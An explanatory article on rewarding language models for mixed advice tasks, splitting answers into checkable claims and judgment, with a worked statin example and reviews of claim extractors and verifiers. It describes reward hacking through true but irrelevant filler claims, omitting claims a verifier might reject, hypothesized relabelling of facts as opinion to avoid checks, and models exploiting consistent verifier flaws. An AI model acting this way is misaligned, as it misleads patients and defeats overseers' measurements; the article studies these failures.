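# Splitting advice into checkable claims and judgment when rewarding language models

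## What does it mean to split an answer into checkable claims and a judgment?

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. The model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. It then writes answers to sample requests, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of how the finished model handles a request for help depends on what the reward measured.

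Choosing a reward for an arithmetic problem is easy because the answer is right or wrong. It is harder for requests for advice about health, money or law, because a good answer contains both statements that evidence can settle and judgments that evidence alone cannot. Such a request is a mixed task. One way to train on mixed tasks is to split the answer, checking the factual statements one by one against sources and scoring the rest by the preferences of people, or of another model that stands in for them.

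### One answer, sentence by sentence

Suppose someone asks, "My ten-year heart risk is about 9%. Should I take a statin?" Statins are tablets that lower cholesterol. A short answer might have these five sentences.

| Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|
| Statins lower LDL cholesterol. | plain fact |
| Of 100 people at your risk who take one for ten years, about three or four avoid heart disease or a stroke because of it. | probability |
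| Statins rarely cause muscle pain. | claim disputed in degree |
| That benefit is worth a daily pill. | value judgment |
| You should take one. | recommendation |

Nobody disputes the sentence about LDL, the form of cholesterol that contributes most clearly to clogged arteries. American guidelines classify statin doses by how much they lower it. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition in which a moderate dose lowers LDL by 30% to just under 50%, and a high dose lowers it by half or more.

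The probability comes from *Should I take a statin?*, a 2023 patient leaflet from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. NICE estimates that a statin spares 3 people in 100 at a risk of 8%, and 4 in 100 at a risk of 10%. It gives no figure for 9%, so "three or four" is an interpolation. The estimate also depends on which calculator produced the 9%, which the question doesn't specify. NICE uses QRISK, and its leaflet counts angina as heart disease. The American calculator, PREVENT-ASCVD, covers heart attacks and strokes, as Khan and Eaton explain in a guide for the American Heart Association, so 9% doesn't mean the same thing on both. One patient's outcome can't show the sentence to be wrong, because it describes a hundred people.

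"Rarely" is hard to check for a different reason, because its meaning is imprecise. Reith and colleagues pooled the records of 123,940 people from 19 double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who had the statin and who had a placebo. Over a median of about four years, 27.1% of the statin group reported muscle pain or weakness, against 26.6% of the placebo group. In the first year the drug accounted for about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people, and after that the trials showed no significant excess. In its leaflet, NICE puts the excess at about 2 in 100. Studies without blinding had suggested far larger risks, which Reith and colleagues attribute to bias. The better measurements are fairly close, so much of the remaining question is whether one or two people in a hundred is "rare". NICE uses "more rarely" in the same leaflet for severe muscle damage, at 3 extra cases in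 10,000. A checker could reasonably pass the sentence because of the trial results or fail it because of the usual meaning of the word.

Whether the benefit is worth a daily pill depends on the person taking it. On NICE's figures, if 100 people at this level of risk took the tablet for ten years, three or four would avoid heart disease or a stroke as a result, and for the other 96 or 97 it would make no difference to either. Some people will think that clearly worth it. Others dislike long-term medication and the blood tests that come with it. NICE asks its readers to work out "which benefits and risks matter most" to them. Further trials would make the figures more precise, but they wouldn't settle what matters most to each person.

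The recommendation depends on all of this, and two official bodies make different ones. NICE's *Recommendations*, the text of its guideline on cardiovascular disease, says doctors should offer a statin when the ten-year risk is 10% or more. Below 10%, they should not rule it out if the person has an informed preference for it or if the calculator may have underestimated the risk. At 9%, then, the decision depends largely on what the patient wants. Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026), in the *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, which replaced the American guideline of 2018, recommend at least a moderate-intensity statin for anyone between 5% and 10%. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the same guideline, words this less strongly, saying that doctors should consider treatment in that range after a discussion with the patient.

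The different calculators explain some of the gap between the two countries, but probably not all of it. NICE's committee accepted that statins are also cost-effective below the 10% threshold, but kept the threshold because it expected more good from raising uptake among people with the most to gain. That was a decision about priorities, and an answer that ends "you should take one" contains a similar decision on behalf of one reader.

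A claim is a statement, taken from an answer, that someone can judge true or false on its own. The sentences about LDL, about the three or four people and about muscle pain each yield at least one claim. The evaluative residue is the rest of the answer. It consists of the value judgment and the recommendation, as well as the weight the answer gives to each point, its tone, and the choice of what to mention.

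### The two kinds of reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers can't pay people to read every answer a model writes during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard method, developers adjust the reward model until σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) comes close to the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to write answers with a higher *r*. A preference reward is any such score for a whole answer, whether it comes from people or from a model in their place.

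Verifiable rewards don't require raters. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. These checks are fast and accurate. But according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of how to reward models for getting facts right, no known method can determine quickly and exactly whether a long factual answer is true.

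Training raises a model's score by any means the scoring allows, including reward hacking, which is raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues saw a clear case in their early experiments, when they rewarded answers for containing many correct facts. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model described him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. These facts are filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the question.

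The usual brake is the KL penalty. Training then aims at

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its own outputs have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty discourages strange outputs that happen to score well. It does nothing to repair the reward itself, and a β low enough to let a model learn better habits also leaves it some room to learn bad ones.

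### Why neither score is enough alone

If the statin answer said that "about seven" people in 100 avoid heart disease or a stroke, instead of "three or four", it would read just as well but overstate the benefit by about a factor of two. Seven is NICE's figure for someone at a risk of 20%. To catch the error, a rater would have to find NICE's leaflet and turn to the right diagram. To judge the muscle-pain sentence, they would need to know about a meta-analysis of 19 trials. Few raters could do this for every sentence of every answer, and Chen and colleagues call human verification of long answers expensive and slow. They also don't think a language model can simply take over as judge, since even the best ones struggle to assess the facts in a long answer. A preference reward used alone therefore does little to consistently train the model to give the right number, and if raters happen to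 like larger benefits, it trains the model to overstate them.

A fact-checker can score the claims in an answer but not the judgment. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced an automatic fact-checker that many later systems resemble. A language model lists the claims in an answer, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The tool deliberately leaves out advice and subjective opinions because no search result could confirm them, so neither "you should take one" nor "you should not take one" receives a score.

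Checking claims one by one also misses slanted selection, because it doesn't detect what an answer leaves out. For example, the sentence "28 in 100 people who take a statin get muscle pain" is correct on NICE's own numbers, so a checker should pass it. But 26 of those 28 would have had muscle pain without the drug. An answer built from sentences like this one could frighten a patient out of taking the drug even though every claim in it is accurate.

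### The general scheme

Combining a factuality reward with a preference reward takes four steps. Claim extraction lists the claims in the answer and identifies the sentences that contain none. A verifier model, usually working from search results or documents, labels each claim as supported or not, and these labels determine the factuality reward. The preference reward covers the rest, in practice by scoring the whole answer. A formula then combines the two rewards into the single number used for training.

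Speed long kept this out of live training, in which a model writes several answers to each request and needs a score for all of them. Song and colleagues' original program took about two minutes per answer when Chen and colleagues timed it. By running the steps in parallel they brought that under five seconds. Their reward for an answer in the proper format is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

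T is the number of claims the extractor found, and F is the number the verifier supported. The first term is close to factual precision, F / T, but adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, measured by F, at a diminishing rate. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and on the judge's preference.

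The statin answer makes the consequences easy to see. Assume for simplicity that its three factual sentences yield one claim each.

| Version of the answer | T | F | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier supports all three claims | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Verifier rejects "rarely" | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Answer omits muscle pain | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

If the verifier is likely to reject the word "rarely", the model gets a higher reward by leaving out muscle pain, unless the judge model detects the omission and W drops to 0. The patient would presumably want to know about this side effect. The table does not include the value judgment or the recommendation. They affect the reward only through W, so reversing the advice from "take one" to "do not take one" changes the total by at most μ, and by nothing if the judge model approves both versions.

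### What the scheme takes for granted

Splitting an answer this way assumes that someone can separate its checkable claims from its judgments. This is hard even for the muscle-pain sentence, which combines a measured frequency and an opinion about what counts as rare in five words. Extraction tools draw the line in different places, and philosophers dispute whether there is a clean line between fact and value.

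Even when an answer is split cleanly into claims and judgment, each score may not measure its own part. A factuality reward measures agreement with the documents that the verifier retrieves, and even official documents can mislead. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) used blinded trials to test 66 side effects listed on statin labels, excluding muscle symptoms and diabetes. The trials showed a significant excess for only four of them. Memory problems and depression were among the unsupported side effects, yet a verifier that retrieved the label would find both listed. The judge who gives the preference score reads the whole answer, and so may reward a confident wrong figure along with the sound advice next to it.

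The last assumption concerns the model in training. Over many rounds, the checkable claims in its answers are inspected closely and the judgment much more loosely. The model might respond by relabelling, which means rewording a factual assertion as an opinion, a hedge, a report of others' views or a vague remark, so that nobody checks it as a fact. For example, "Statins rarely cause muscle pain" might become "many people get on perfectly well with statins", which an extractor could easily pass over as too vague to check. This would remove the risk of a rejected claim, but leave the patient knowing less about the drug. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do this.

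## How are claims extracted, and how much does the method change the score?

To compute a factuality reward, a program first extracts a list of claims from the answer. Different programs can extract different lists from the same answer and so produce different scores, even when the same verifier checks the claims. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran three extractors on the same set of medical answers and used GPT-4o to check the claims from each. The average share of supported claims was 32%, 70% or 82%, depending on the extractor.

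### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to grade biographies written by language models. The program splits a biography into sentences and uses a language model, given eight worked examples, to break each sentence into independent facts. It then checks the facts against Wikipedia and scores the biography by the share that are supported, with a penalty for texts that yield fewer than ten facts. Song and colleagues point out that FActScore doesn't replace pronouns with names, so one of its claims reads "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying the person. It also turns everything into a claim, including opinions.

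SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and added two steps. One rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and the other discards claims that aren't relevant to the question. SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. The extra steps are slow. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4, and they found that the relevance check discarded claims that a search could have verified.

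Song and colleagues' own tool, VeriScore, extracts claims with one prompt. The model is given the question and a marked sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after. It must write only claims that describe a single event or state, and each claim must include the details of time, place and identity needed to understand it on its own. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments, although Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

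Claimify, from Microsoft Research, separates these decisions again. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe three stages that follow the splitting into sentences:

1. Selection. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can reject the sentence, keep it whole, or rewrite it so that only the verifiable part remains.
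2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows two readings. If the question and the surrounding text don't settle the reading, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that was clear.
3. Decomposition. The model writes the claims and puts anything it has inferred from context in square brackets.

Newer systems keep most of this sequence. They mainly change how finely they split each sentence into claims, and some train the extractor to suit a particular verifier.

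### Precision and F1@K

Factual precision, P = F / T, is the supported share of the extracted claims. Used alone, it favours very short answers, since a model can state one safe fact and stop. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a kind of recall, which compares the detail level F with a target number of supported claims K:

R = min(F / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If F is zero, F1@K is zero. Suppose K is 10 and three models answer the same question.

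| Answer | T | F | P | R | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims, all supported | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Twelve claims, three unsupported | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Twenty claims, five unsupported | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The short answer ranks first by precision and last by F1@10. Under F1@10, recall stops rising after ten supported claims, so more detail doesn't raise the score. In the reward that Chen and colleagues used in training, log(1 + F) keeps growing with the number of supported claims, F.

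The score depends heavily on K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims their extractor found in all the models' answers for a given type of task. An answer therefore scores lower if the other models write longer ones, and a different extractor would produce a different K.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of them, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. A low precision therefore often reflects a lack of clear evidence in the search results rather than errors in the claims.

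### How small should a claim be?

Splitting a sentence into more claims can give it partial credit. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and was not a food critic. If an extractor writes two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic, both contain an error and precision is 0. If it writes four claims, one for each attribute, two are correct and precision is 50%.

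Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people from each of 12 language models and changed only the extraction step of FActScore. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method that split sentences with a grammatical parser and produced claims like "Rights are civil". The methods that prompted a language model all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The number of claims didn't predict the score. The prompt that produced the most claims, 43.5 per biography, and the one that produced the fewest, 20.2, both averaged 33.0%.

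GPT-4's biographies ranked first of the 12 under every prompted method and third under the parser. So on biographies, which are full of names and dates, switching between prompted methods moves the score by a couple of points and doesn't change which model ranks first. The extractors also cause some of the remaining error. When Wanner and colleagues removed the claims that the original sentence didn't support, the average score rose by about 2.5 to 4 points under each method, which is more than the gap between the best and worst prompts.

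No rule determines how finely a sentence should be split into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, or further into claims such as "California exists". They leave claim size out of their criteria for a good extractor.

The best claim size may depend on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on claims containing between one and sixteen facts. One small Llama model, using retrieved passages, was most confident about claims with two facts, while FActScore is designed to produce claims with one. Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when splitting made the verifier more confident. They report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12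 in accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rewarding an extractor for the verifier's confidence turned out to be risky. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried Lu and colleagues' method on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The method produced fewer than two claims per answer, and the verifier then caught only 8% of the answers that contained unsupported material. Their own extractor, trained with a reward that also included a checklist of claim quality, raised this to 50%. On average across six tests, it wrote about 8 claims per text, against 23 for FActScore, and its claims led to the most accurate verdicts, though other methods did better on some of the tests. When they removed the checklist and the preliminary training on good examples, and rewarded the extractor mainly for correct verdicts, it wrote coarser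 claims and did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than it had with no training.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the claims it checks. A program maps which people, places and things a sentence links together. If the map is compact and connected, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise, it checks the links one by one and writes separate claims only for those it can't settle. The verifier always has the full sentence, so it can take words like "not" and "rarely" into account.

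### How much context should a claim carry?

An extracted claim can omit context that made the original sentence true. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence reports that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and reject the claim, although the original sentence was accurate.

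One test measures how often missing context changes the verdict on a claim. A language model rewrites each claim to restore all the missing context, a search collects evidence for both versions, and a verifier judges each. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on which of four extractors wrote the claims and which of two search engines supplied the evidence. These claims passed or failed because of how the extractor had shortened them.

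The problem is probably worse for advice, which is full of conditions. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a doctor may refer the patient to a specialist *if* some tests are rare. FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare" as a claim, although the answer included it only as a condition. In the statin answer, "at your risk" refers to the 9% risk given in the question. An extractor that doesn't use the question could produce the claim that three or four people in 100 avoid heart disease or a stroke, which is about right at a 9% risk but far too low at 20%. VeriScore and Claimify both take the question as input for this reason.

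### Repeated, trivial and important claims

A model can raise its precision without learning any facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100%. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text reached over 80% precision with almost no substantial content. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because if K is 10 and the extractor keeps the repeats, the biography also has perfect recall.

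Their remedy, Core, sits between extraction and verification. It needs a list of statements that hold for nearly any subject, such as "this person exists", which a person or a language model can write. For each claim *c*, another model estimates the probability that *c* is true given one of these statements *h*, and Core assigns the weight

w(c) = min over h of [−log p(c | h)]

A claim that is 99% likely given that the subject exists has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of about 3. Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another and most or all follow from the original text. This reduces ten copies of "Biden is a human" to one, and subtracting a small constant from every weight removes that one as well. These conditions also prevent hedging. If an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, the model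 no longer earns credit for the half that is right. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a program with simpler rules for a similar purpose. It flags claims that still contain two assertions, lists that have lost a name or number, and near-duplicates.

Removing obvious claims doesn't remove filler. The facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes were varied and fairly specific, so they could pass both of Core's tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow an extra step that sets a claim's weight to zero if a model classifies it as irrelevant. Filtering can also remove useful claims. When Huang and colleagues applied Core to claims from medical answers, it discarded about 40% of them and was no more likely to keep valid claims than faulty ones.

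Precision and F1@K count every claim once, so a wrong figure for the benefit of a statin lowers the score as much as a wrong date for its approval. But the extractor unintentionally gives some statements extra weight by splitting them into several claims. Song and colleagues show SAFE turning one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The model therefore earns or loses credit up to four times for the same remark.

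Weighting claims deliberately would be better, but someone would have to choose the weights. Fact-checkers who rank claims use criteria such as public interest and potential harm. Metropolitansky and Larson consider these criteria subjective and leave them out of Claimify. Potential harm is an obvious criterion for medical advice, but using it would bring a value judgment into the factuality reward.

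### Medical answers

The choice of extractor matters far more for medical answers than for biographies. Huang and colleagues took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and had a language model rewrite the doctors' answers to be clearer and more empathetic. They compared FActScore and VeriScore with their own extractor, MedScore, whose prompt contains instructions and examples written for medical text. One verifier checked the extracted claims using GPT-4o's own knowledge, and another used passages retrieved from medical literature.

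| Extractor | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Score with GPT-4o | Score with medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 82% | 65% |

Two annotators examined the claims extracted from three of the answers. They judged 61 of FActScore's 75 claims (81.3%) faulty. Many concerned events that no source could confirm, such as a conversation with the patient's doctor. Others had lost their context or repeated another claim. Nine of VeriScore's ten claims were valid, but MedScore extracted 28 valid claims and 11 faulty ones from the same answers. Three answers are too few to trust the exact percentages, but the counts for all 300 answers are also consistent with FActScore extracting too much and VeriScore too little.

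VeriScore's 82% is a weak measure of the answers' quality, because it rests on about four claims per answer and Huang and colleagues left answers without claims out of the average. VeriScore found nothing to check in 54% of a second set of answers, informal health advice from Yahoo. From one of these, MedScore extracted the sentence "quick weight loss is never healthy". MedScore's developers made these comparisons and designed it on the Reddit answers, so we should expect it to have some advantage there. The spread in scores also depends on the verifier. When the verifier was a medical language model that accepted most claims of any kind, scores ranged from 84% to 95%.

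The biography results are therefore a poor guide to mixed tasks. A developer training a model on health questions with VeriScore's extractor would reward or penalise only a small part of each answer. With FActScore's extractor, the developer would often penalise the model for sentences that nobody could check.

### What the filters remove

Extractors follow different rules for content that isn't plainly factual. VeriScore ignores fiction, advice and opinion. ElementCheck removes subjective comments and imperative sentences before it searches for evidence. Claimify also works within sentences, keeping only the verifiable part. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a good extractor takes the 50 stars and 13 stripes from a sentence about "the iconic American flag" and leaves out "iconic".

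MedScore may check advice that VeriScore discards. Huang and colleagues regard an instruction like "Take ibuprofen for your pain" as a claim in the wrong grammatical form, and their method aims to turn it into a statement about treatment that a verifier can compare with medical sources.

The rules also conflict over reported speech. Huang and colleagues want the extractor to remove an opening such as "They said", so that the verifier tests what follows. Magomere and colleagues instruct their extractor to preserve attribution, which makes the claim one about what somebody said. Claimify's example "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]" is also a claim about John's position. If the extractor removes the opening from "Some doctors say that statins damage memory", the claim should fail, because the blinded trials found no significant excess of memory problems. If it keeps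 the opening, the claim passes as long as some doctors do say so, which leaves room for relabelling a claim as reported speech.

The table shows these rules applied by hand to the five sentences about statins. The language models that apply them would not always follow them this neatly.

| Sentence | FActScore | VeriScore | Claimify | MedScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins lower LDL cholesterol. | claim | claim | claim | claim |
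| Of 100 people at your risk, three or four benefit. | claim, without the 9% | claim | claim | claim |
| Statins rarely cause muscle pain. | claim | claim | claim, perhaps without "rarely" | claim |
| That benefit is worth a daily pill. | claim | dropped | dropped | probably dropped |
| You should take one. | claim | dropped | dropped | probably a claim about treatment |

Suppose each entry yields one claim, and the verifier supports the first three sentences but finds no source for the value judgment or for what "you" should do. Precision is then 3/5, or 60%, under FActScore and 100% under VeriScore and Claimify. Under MedScore, it depends on which country's guideline the verifier retrieves. If the last claim becomes "a statin is recommended at a ten-year risk of 9%", the American guideline should support it, for a precision of 100%. NICE's guideline might not, because it leaves the decision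 at that level largely to the patient. Precision would then be 75%.

Trimming a sentence can change its meaning. If Claimify's language model removes "rarely" from "Statins rarely cause muscle pain" because it classifies the word as opinion, like "iconic", the remaining claim is "Statins cause muscle pain". That claim would probably pass because it is true for a small minority of patients, but the original sentence was meant to reassure. If the model keeps "rarely", the verifier has to decide what counts as rare.

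### How reliably do people and programs tell fact from opinion?

Every filter is built on the assumption that a reader can recognise a factual statement. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from Copilot's answers according to whether each contained a factual claim. All three were familiar with language technology, and one was an author of the study. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round. After two practice rounds in which the annotators discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72, and 0.86 for the labels they felt sure of. Much of that agreement seems to have come from a convention they worked out together, so untrained raters would probably agree less.

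Metropolitansky and Larson then tested several extractors against these labels, running all of them on the same version of GPT-4o. They counted an extractor as finding a factual claim in a sentence if it wrote at least one claim for that sentence.

| Extractor | Wrote a claim where annotators saw one | Wrote a claim where annotators saw none | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.5% | 93.5% | 65.0% |
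| VeriScore | 67.8% | 2.1% | 79.0% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 11.7% | 91.8% |

A factual claim appeared in 63% of the sentences, so SAFE did barely better than a program that always answered "yes", which would be right 63% of the time. VeriScore almost never classified an opinion as a fact, but it missed nearly a third of the factual sentences. A finer test split each sentence into separate pieces of information. VeriScore captured 56% of the verifiable pieces, and Claimify captured 88%. Claimify's result is impressive, but the team that built it also ran the labelling, and the test used only one collection of answers.

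Annotators still disagree in later work. In Magomere and colleagues' study, three of the authors judged claims from 25 answers for verifiability and four other qualities, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality. In Huang and colleagues' study, two annotators looked for faults in medical claims and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

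Formatting can make the distinction harder. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a list item that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources." It is a recommendation, which Claimify should drop, if the heading is about what businesses should do, but a factual claim if the heading is about what a company has done. In their tests, Claimify's preceding context was limited to five sentences, so in a long list it could miss the heading. Chatbots often give advice in lists like this, so the same item may count as fact or advice depending on how far down the list it appears.

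## How reliable is the checker, and what happens when a model trains against it?

After an extractor lists the claims in an answer, the verifier labels each one, and its mistakes become errors in the factuality reward. When developers are only comparing finished models, a modest number of mistakes mostly makes the scores noisier. The same mistakes can do more damage in training, because the model can learn to write claims that the verifier wrongly accepts.

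### From a claim to a verdict

Most verifiers write a search query for the claim, collect passages from a search engine, and have a language model judge the claim against the passages. *EAVer* (2026) traces this design to FacTool, a fact-checking program from 2023. One claim in the statin answer is "Of 100 people with a ten-year risk of 9% who take a statin for ten years, three or four avoid heart disease or a stroke because of it." This agrees with NICE's figures, but a verifier could still reject it for several reasons.

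- **No evidence found.** NICE publishes figures for risks of 8% and 10%. A verifier that looks for "9%" may find nothing and label the claim unsupported.
- **Poor sources.** The search might return an advertisement for a supplement which says that statins don't work.
- **Evidence about something else.** NICE's figure of seven in 100 applies to people at a risk of 20%. If the verifier overlooks the difference, it will treat that figure as a contradiction. In biographies, the same error happens when two people share a name.
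- **A verdict swayed by wording.** Repetition or an emphatic phrase in the passages can outweigh what they establish. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE read repetitive, misleading search results and concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

SAFE sends five queries per claim but reads only the short snippets on the results page, which often duplicate each other and leave out context. Another checker, BAFE, sends one query and processes the top five results more carefully, and its verdicts match people's more often. FaStFact collects longer chunks of documents to avoid the same problems with snippets. Wang and colleagues explain that it also saves time by skipping some searches when its language model already has high confidence about a claim. It could therefore accept a false claim without searching if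 the model rates that claim as true with high confidence.

### Supported, or merely not contradicted?

A verifier can accept only claims that the evidence supports, or it can accept any claim that the evidence doesn't contradict. These two tests give different results only when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, which happens often.

| What the search finds | Test for support | Test for no contradiction |
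|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the claim | accept | accept |
| Evidence against the claim | reject | reject |
| Nothing conclusive | reject, even if the claim is true | accept, even if the claim is false |

Song and colleagues had people check claims against search results. Those claims would score 55% if the search results had to support a claim for it to pass, and over 97% if they only had to not contradict it.

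A checker that accepts only claims supported by a source will reject true claims that few people have written about or that its search missed. Training against it rewards a model for favoring well-documented facts, even when the person asking needs to know about a rare drug interaction. If the checker instead accepts any claim that no source contradicts, it will pass false claims that sources don't address, such as almost any made-up detail about an obscure person's childhood. A model trained against it could earn rewards by inventing such details.

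Some verifiers keep uncertain cases separate, such as the grader described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which marks each claim true, false or unsure. The third label gives a reader more information, but using the grader as a training reward requires assigning "unsure" a number. Giving it zero recreates the test for support, and giving it full credit recreates the test for no contradiction. Choosing a value in between means deciding how much credit an unverifiable claim should get.

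### How often do verifiers agree with people?

In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert annotators. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly found that a checker with access to tools matched the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Annotators get tired and run short of time, and the study cites evidence that an assertive tone affects how many errors they notice.

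OpenAI tested a different grader, one with web access, on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. People and the grader agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more genuine errors than people did, but it doesn't give a count. The 75% figure is hard to interpret because some of the disagreements are human errors, and OpenAI, which built the grader, judged which ones.

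Some newer figures are much higher, but they come from easier comparisons. *CAAFC* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.946 between language models and the majority view of three postgraduate volunteers. It counted only labels on which the language models were unanimous, which probably removed many hard cases. In *Peerify* (2026), a dataset of claims from peer reviews, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. But good test labels don't guarantee that a verifier will do well, and none of the verifiers tested on those claims had an accuracy above 0.38.

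Small changes to the set-up also affect reliability. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared two judges that both ran on GPT-4o and differed only in the prompt and in how a program read the reply. One agreed with the reference labels 63% of the time and the other 78%.

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a checker errs more often when it accepts claims or when it rejects them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore and found that it agreed with people on 84% of claims, but was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected. We would expect this pattern from a checker that tests whether claims are supported, because it can reject a true claim when it finds no evidence for it.

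### Why training makes errors matter more

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. A simple model shows why. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If a right verdict earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected rewards are

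correct answer: 1 − ρ⁻

wrong answer: ρ⁺

and the gap between them is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. If these errors strike at random, J is 0.7. The model still earns more by being right, and it learns more slowly than it would from a perfect verifier.

Now suppose the 10% of wrong answers that the verifier accepts all belong to one type, such as answers with a particular stock phrase, and that the verifier accepts this type every time. A test on a fixed set of answers gives the same ρ⁺ as before. But a wrong answer of this type now earns a reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.8 on average, so training favours this type of wrong answer. As the model writes more of them, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts rises from 10% towards 100%.

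Experiments suggest that some models can learn despite many wrong rewards, but that models can also exploit a consistent flaw in the checker. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing a certain word. Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the flaw took effect only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

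A verifier can also get worse as the model it checks gets better. In another experiment from the survey, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a strong model's. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it only suggests what might happen over a long training run. If the effect carries over, an audit done before training will overstate how reliable the verifier is by the end.

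### Judges that accept empty answers

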